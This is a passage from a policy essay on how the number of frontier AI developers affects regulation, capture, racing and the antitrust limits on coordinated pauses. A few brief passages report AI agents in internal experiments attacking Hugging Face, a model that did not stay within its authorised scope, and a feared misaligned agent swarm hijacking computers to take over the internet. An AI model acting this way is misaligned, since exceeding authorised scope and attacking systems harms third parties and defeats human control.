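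In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends that a specialised regulator impose broad safety, security and transparency requirements on these companies. The promise has not produced a law, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

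These three works are less independent than they seem, because all come mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Markus Anderljung is an author of each. All three describe the industry as small in 2024 and 2025, but none claims that governments should keep it small.

If the number of developers grew, a regulator could still use rules that are easy to check, such as a required test with a pass mark. But its judgements would be poorer, because developers could pass the test without meeting its purpose, and the test would go out of date as models changed.

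### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies rather than particular models. In their illustrative text, the law covers any person or firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would answer for its whole operation, including models it uses only internally.

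Compute thresholds miss some capable models and, over time, cover ordinary ones. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working on a question for longer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models also cross a fixed threshold.

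The other reason to regulate companies rather than individual models is that some dangers come from how a company operates. It may guard its training secrets badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together in a system more dangerous than any one of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

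They also object to using a model's dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation. If a company came under regulation only after finding that its model could help make a weapon, it would have a good reason not to test for that ability.

Entity-based regulation deals well with the 260 weekly updates because inspectors can examine how a company tests its updates without repeating every test. But it works only if the dangerous developers are also the big spenders. According to the estimates discussed earlier, OpenAI used about $8 billion of computing for research in 2025. A fast follower that reached similar capability for a tenth of that would spend $800 million and fall below a $1 billion threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more firms and bring back the shortage of inspectors. So this proposal, too, depends on a concentrated industry, although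 its proponents expect the high threshold to reduce the pressure towards concentration by sparing small firms.

### Whom the current laws cover

American states have mostly combined thresholds for training compute and revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute to identify frontier models and revenue to identify large companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with Illinois's SB 315 law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold and no revenue test.

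| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
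| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Transparency, a safety framework, incident reporting | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, plus others that the European Commission designates | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |

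None of the American laws in the table works like drug approval. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that most of what the public learns comes from documents the developers write themselves. Having few developers helps regulators most in the step of judging models, but California has mostly left that step to the developers.

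California has begun to build a profession of independent AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate these auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register from 2029, and some may earn a government credential, but no developer has to hire one. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered agencies to move up some of the deadlines by about a year and to consider stronger measures, including a shutdown mechanism that the government could verify. In November the state published recommendations for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The legislature would still have to turn these into law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and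 colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

The number of covered models will rise if the thresholds stay where they are. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expect more models to pass these thresholds each year than the year before.

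They also forecast how many models a moving threshold would cover. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, by their median forecast. The 60 evaluators in the example would then average about four per model. The fixed European threshold would cover 103 to 306 models, leaving two to six evaluators for every ten. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold of this sort as one option for Britain.

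These are counts of models, and one company may train twenty of them. The revenue test in California and New York also limits the number of fully covered companies, however many models cross the compute threshold. But a threshold that rises with the frontier stops covering models that were dangerous when they were at the frontier. Such models are no less dangerous afterwards, and by then many more developers can build them. The forecast doesn't measure this risk. Whether the regulator can safely stop monitoring these models depends on how well everyone else has prepared in the meantime.

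### Why a short list may lead to capture

So far the argument favours a small industry. The case against it starts from the theory of regulatory capture.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a weaker safety rule would be worth $100 million to AI developers and a lobbying campaign to get it would cost $15 million. If there are five equal developers, each gains $20 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. If there are fifty, each gains only $2 million, so none would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Members of the public have even less reason to lobby. If the weaker rule costs Americans $100 million in expected harm, that is about 30 cents each, so hardly anyone would contact a senator about it.

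George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Apart from subsidies, an industry can ask the state to keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or support prices. In AI, a costly licence would keep out new competitors, and a ban on open-weight models would hold back substitutes. Stigler's is a strong claim, and industries have fought many rules that they still oppose.

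Companies can capture a regulator without bribing officials or even asking for favors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that capture often grows out of ordinary contact between officials and firms, especially in technical fields. The company knows much more than the regulator, so Ball thinks it is hard for the regulator not to defer. Concentration makes this worse. If five firms employ most of the people who understand frontier models, a regulator has to learn from those firms and hire from them, and it may lose staff to them.

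Outside auditors also depend more on each developer when there are only a few. Offending one client would lose an auditor a fifth of its market if there were five possible clients, but only a fiftieth if there were fifty. According to Mondaq, California's new law forbids an auditor to take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or to assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the client in the past 12 months. Those rules address conflicts of interest in particular audits, but they don't increase the number of possible clients.

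The risk of industry influence also depends on the form of regulation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that companies may find it easier to lobby the people who write detailed rules than the people who review individual cases. But reviews depend on subjective judgement, which leaves more room for favours, and a regulator that never has to write its own rules may never build its own expertise. Having only a few developers makes close, flexible supervision possible, but its reliance on judgement also makes it the hardest kind for outsiders to check.

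### What the evidence on lobbying shows

There is little direct evidence about AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (the power to decide which problems officials discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. These informed opinions can't establish whether lobbying changed any particular law, or whether fifty firms would have had less influence than five.

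Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, dropping provisions on safety and liability from the final law. On the other side, Moses repeats one person's estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety in California state legislation. The estimate is rough and comes from a forum post, but even if the true number is three times higher, a single large company could hire a bigger team.

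Concentration may not be the main cause. Ball argues that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He also lists other groups, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, that might push a central regulator to slow AI down to protect their own work. These groups would be just as powerful if there were fifty AI developers. Olson's argument also assumes that the members of a small group want the same thing, but frontier developers often don't. A company that sells access to a closed model gains from limits on open weights, while Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, loses from them.

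### Do the exemptions answer the critics?

Critics who talk about regulatory capture in AI often mean that leading companies support strict rules to shut out small ones. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), partly in reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He objected that a general-purpose model is like a pen or a computer, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that a licensing system that demanded such a guarantee would leave powerful models in the hands of a few companies and their governments. David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking capture in October 2025, well before he criticized Amodei in 2026.

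Amodei answered in a public statement in October 2025 that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had supported that exemption to protect startups, which are among its most important customers.

SB 53 mostly supports his claim. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few startups can afford. Of these, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the section on fines covers only these large developers. "Exempt" is slightly too strong, since a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold still has to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical incidents. The amended New York law uses the same cutoff.

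His reply works less well in Europe. Anthropic also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies whatever a company earns. A startup that trained a model slightly larger than DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have the same basic duties as Google.

The exemptions also matter less while the duties are light. A company with billions in revenue can publish a framework and report incidents for a trivial share of its budget, and a startup could probably manage it too. If California adopts binding safety standards or puts auditors inside companies, compliance will cost far more, and a firm would face that cost all at once when its revenue passed $500 million, perhaps just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. Amodei's argument would then depend on whether legislators raised the duties gradually with a company's size.

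The two kinds of capture would lead to opposite laws. If large developers were using regulation to keep others out, the rules would be strict, expensive to follow, and applied to small companies too. If they were using their influence to avoid regulation, the rules would be mild for everyone. The American statutes look much more like the second case, as do the changes to SB 53 that Winshell describes. Exempting small firms is a good response to Howard and Sacks, but it doesn't address the concern that the rules are too mild for large firms.

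### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise them. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight, and says it took place while Governor Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI bills to sign.

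Because only six companies were involved, the government could easily identify most of America's frontier developers and their main chip supplier, get them into one room and have them accept the same text. It is hard to imagine the same meeting with fifty developers. But the companies took on no duty that a court could enforce. A company that dismissed its auditor the next day might suffer some embarrassment and face questions from customers or investors.

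The accord is weak evidence for Olson's theory, even though the theory would predict a result like this. The Trump administration opposed strict AI regulation for its own reasons, including competition with China, and might have offered fifty companies the same terms. Moses notes that the Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's. Better evidence would be a case where a government wanted binding rules but failed to get them because a few companies resisted. California is closer to that case because its legislature wanted more regulation than it got.

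Voluntary commitments can later become mandatory. In 2023 several frontier developers made safety commitments to the Biden White House, and a few months later an executive order required reports on the largest training runs. The Trump administration then cancelled the order. The small number of companies made the voluntary commitments quick to obtain, but whether they became binding, and stayed binding, depended on who was president.

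### Punishing a company that everyone uses

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company earns. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, as Bloomberg's sources said, it took in that amount in about eight minutes. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, or about 24 minutes of revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Anthropic would be nearly $2 billion. A concentrated industry needs penalties set as a share of revenue, because a fixed fine that would ruin a startup is too small to deter a company of this size.

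Concentration makes it harder for a government to stop a company from offering a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a frontier system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and public agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. If two equal companies supplied the market and a regulator suspended one, the other would have to double its capacity immediately. With ten equal companies, each of the remaining nine would need about 11% more. In a market with only two suppliers, both the regulator and the suppliers know how disruptive a suspension would be. Ritchie and colleagues compare leading AI systems to the largest banks, whose failure would hurt everyone who relies on them, and treat this as a reason to regulate such companies at the source. This reliance also makes the harshest penalties less believable, as governments found in 2008 when they rescued banks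 that they might have preferred to let fail.

Smaller countries have even less leverage. Ritchie and colleagues warn that a frontier company might leave the British market if British rules required more than it already does elsewhere. The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is larger. If five companies make all the best models, the departure of even one is a serious loss. A country with thirty suppliers could be stricter because losing one would matter less. Open-weight models weaken the threat of leaving, since people can keep using a copy they have already downloaded.

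Concentration helps a government most in identifying and inspecting developers, because it greatly reduces the work involved and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It also helps officials judge developers' arguments by giving them time to read long and difficult ones properly, but they will depend more on the companies' own experts to tell them whether the arguments are right. Concentration makes enforcement harder. Having fewer companies to prosecute saves some legal work, but this matters little if each company can easily organise against a new rule and the country would struggle to do without its products. California, which has gone further than most American states, caps its fines at about what Anthropic takes in as revenue in eight minutes. Penalties tied to turnover and a staff of independent experts would reduce the harm.

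## Does competition weaken safety, and may rivals agree to slow down?

Governments would have less to enforce if AI companies took enough care on their own. But precautions take time and computing power, and a developer that spends a month testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Competition could therefore make every developer less careful than it would like to be. Developers could address this by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement would run a serious risk of violating American antitrust law.

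### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

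and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 1.

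Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, the two amounts are equal:

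s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams mean less safety because each team expects to win less often. Its own recklessness then seldom harms it, but cutting corners still gives it the same advantage. The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving the enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

The teams' precautions also depend on what they know. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at Δ/e (again up to 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

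| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 4 | 5% | 4% | 34% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Adding a team usually raises the risk, but not always. When skill matters a lot and nobody knows who has it, up to eight teams can race at these settings without any of them cutting safety. When teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams cut safety in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But each team also becomes more reckless at any given capability as rivals are added, and by ten teams this effect outweighs the first. Armstrong and his co-authors think that dividing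 teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

Frontier developers can test each other's released models, though they keep some models hidden, so the case in which every team knows every other team's capability is probably the closest to reality. In that case, adding a team always raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's expected lead, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams.

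In the model, the race ends when one developer wins, and what the losers do makes no difference. But real companies release one AI system after another, and the company in fifth place can also have an accident. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%. With ten developers it would be 18%, even if competition didn't make any of them less careful.

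A later model, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, suggests that the number of racers may matter less than what they expect to win or lose. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, developed the model, which has only two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning.

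Two racers can then end up in one of four situations. Both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause while each fears that the other won't. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In this model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. A larger prize leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep, which makes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" relevant here.

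### Do customers reward safety?

Neither model includes customers, who may prefer a careful supplier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that commercial pressure can produce a "Race to the Top" as well as a race to the bottom. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

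Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew a stronger conclusion in September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model. Companies would not need a pact if each of them delayed dangerous products because releasing them would be bad for business.

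The race model can accommodate this view if a share k of what a team loses through precautions comes back to it as customers, recruits and goodwill. The team's score then becomes c − (1 − k)s, and the equilibrium safety level, when nobody knows anyone's capability, becomes μ/(en(1 − k)). With five teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, raising k from zero to one half cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. With ten teams, the same change cuts it only from 80% to 60%. If k reaches 1, a team loses nothing by taking precautions and has no reason to skimp on them.

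So the two camps disagree mainly about the size of k, which probably differs between precautions. Customers soon notice if an assistant leaks files, but they can't see how well a developer isolates the agents in its internal experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in such experiments. When somebody misuses a model, the victim is often someone who never chose the supplier.

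Liability could also give companies a reason to avoid harming third parties, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage pays for at most 1% of it. Concentration helps here, because a large company has more to lose than a smaller competitor.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, which ultimately led to deaths. Airlines care a great deal about safety, and Boeing lost billions of dollars when regulators grounded the plane, but they did so only after two crashes.

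The blogger thezvi raises a different problem with Amodei's argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei admits that a safety-minded company has the most influence when it leads. But to lead, it has to build powerful AI quickly, which pushes its rivals to hurry too. If the standard it sets is still too low, its good example may not justify the acceleration.

### What the companies did in 2026

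In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants for increasingly capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the rule Δ/e in the race model, where the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The change is good evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because a company known for caution wrote the connection into its own policy.

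A more charitable reading is that a team that thinks its rivals careless has a reason to stay ahead, even if it feels no hostility toward them. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. But as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, every developer may believe it is more careful than the others, and then none of them stops.

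The summer's events fit the race model less well. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) puts the training pause at two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei later wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

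The companies made these decisions without waiting for a rival to do the same, so competition clearly leaves some room for restraint, though it is harder to tell how much. Open-weight models lag by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of the lead and a six-week pause about a third. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two strongest developers, and the race model predicts that the strongest will be the most careful. Both also acted after an embarrassing incident had made the danger visible. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of what a company in fifth place would do, or of whether companies would take a precaution that lasts a year.

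### Proposals to slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observes that, for longer delays, each developer faces a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. Felstead notes that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked developers to stop large training runs for six months, gathered tens of thousands of signatures but did not lead any developer to pause.

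On 28 July 2026 employees of the developers made their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They work inside the companies and can see this pressure firsthand, though people who want a slowdown were more likely to sign.

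On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he saw little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

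Two things persuaded Amodei that the time had come. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one in July, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at that forecast.

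His plan has three steps.

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
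- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. He compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators would also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because a company can hold back more safely if it would soon learn that a rival had broken an agreement.

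Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised similar evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the full plan, in the judgment of Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Trump refused to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

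Verification is a serious problem for the second and third steps. Amodei takes the SALT treaties as a model for a "speed limit" on self-improvement. The New Indian Express replies that those treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, while a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This is a reason to use embedded evaluators, who would be inside the building. But that works only where a government or company lets them in, which is least likely in China.

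Critics also object to who would run such a system. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially since Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. Il Foglio describes the plan as a cartel of the largest American companies, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else.

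### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. Section 1 may apply if OpenAI and Anthropic promise each other to stop training for two weeks, but it doesn't apply if OpenAI decides by itself to stop, even if the decision leaves customers with a worse product.

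Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. They apply the harsher per se rule to a few kinds of agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output. These agreements are illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' motives.

Felstead argues that a joint pause looks much like a limit on output, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court could therefore condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer. The pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy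 of the Sherman Act". Courts applying the rule of reason weigh effects on competition, and the claim that competition itself is dangerous has no obvious place in that analysis.

An agreement to share threat information carries much less antitrust risk. Developers that warn their rivals about new attacks still compete with them, and each remains free to release whatever it likes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber-threat information for security purposes (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). It is less clear whether the exemption covers information about other dangers in AI models.

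The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint safety research limited protection under antitrust law. Courts judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it helps companies that test models together but not companies that agree to stop building them.

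Even joint testing raises legal concerns. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead has assessed the legal risk of each.

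| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | Developers, under conditions they agree on together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
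| Legal duty | Legislators | Very low, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring |

Companies can lawfully set up a voluntary pause by themselves, but any developer can end it whenever it likes. To make a pause last, the developers need firm commitments, notices to each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. But each of these would help to prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

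A European case shows why regulators are wary of technical agreements that don't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had assured each other that they would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, which ended competition to improve the technology.

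That case fell under European rather than American law, and the carmakers agreed to limit something useful, whereas AI developers would be limiting something that may be dangerous. For AI, the risk comes mostly from common safety standards. Developers who agree on a standard may also reach an understanding not to exceed it, and the standard then limits how safe their systems become.

### A lawsuit and a possible waiver

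On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress would reduce the value of a subscription. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the complaint argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the engineers that competition was too dangerous.

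The plaintiffs have difficulty showing that the companies agreed on anything. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. That remark could suggest a willingness to act together before the law allowed it. But Altman's concrete promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI produces, and Musk's three words contain no promise. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by several companies isn't enough alone.

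The complaint also cites the July letter, whose signatories were asking for government action. American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, even from rivals. The case looks weak on the public facts, but it could still discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages as well as the chance of losing.

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest developers. Their concern is reasonable, since the same companies set prices and release dates, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the safety conversations also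 covered those subjects.

Officials could also clarify the law without changing it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines describing collaborations between competitors that they were unlikely to challenge, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

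New guidelines would help less than a waiver, because they would not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* or state attorneys general. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance.

Legislation avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a law have not agreed with each other to do so. It also covers companies that would never join voluntarily. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method of pacing. His November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would remove the legal risk of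 a cartel, but critics could still call it regulatory capture, as The American Conservative already does with the plan.

### How the number of firms matters

Companies can reach an agreement more easily when there are few of them, because fewer pairs have to trust each other. Three companies make three pairs, five make ten, and fifty make 1,225.

Keeping the agreement also gets harder as firms are added, and the standard economic model of a cartel shows how quickly. Suppose that n equal firms share a profit of 1 in every period while they cooperate. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which cooperation collapses and competition removes the profit for everyone. Let δ be what a firm would pay today for a dollar of profit in the next period. Each firm keeps the agreement if its share of all present and future profits is worth at least as much as the single gain from cheating:

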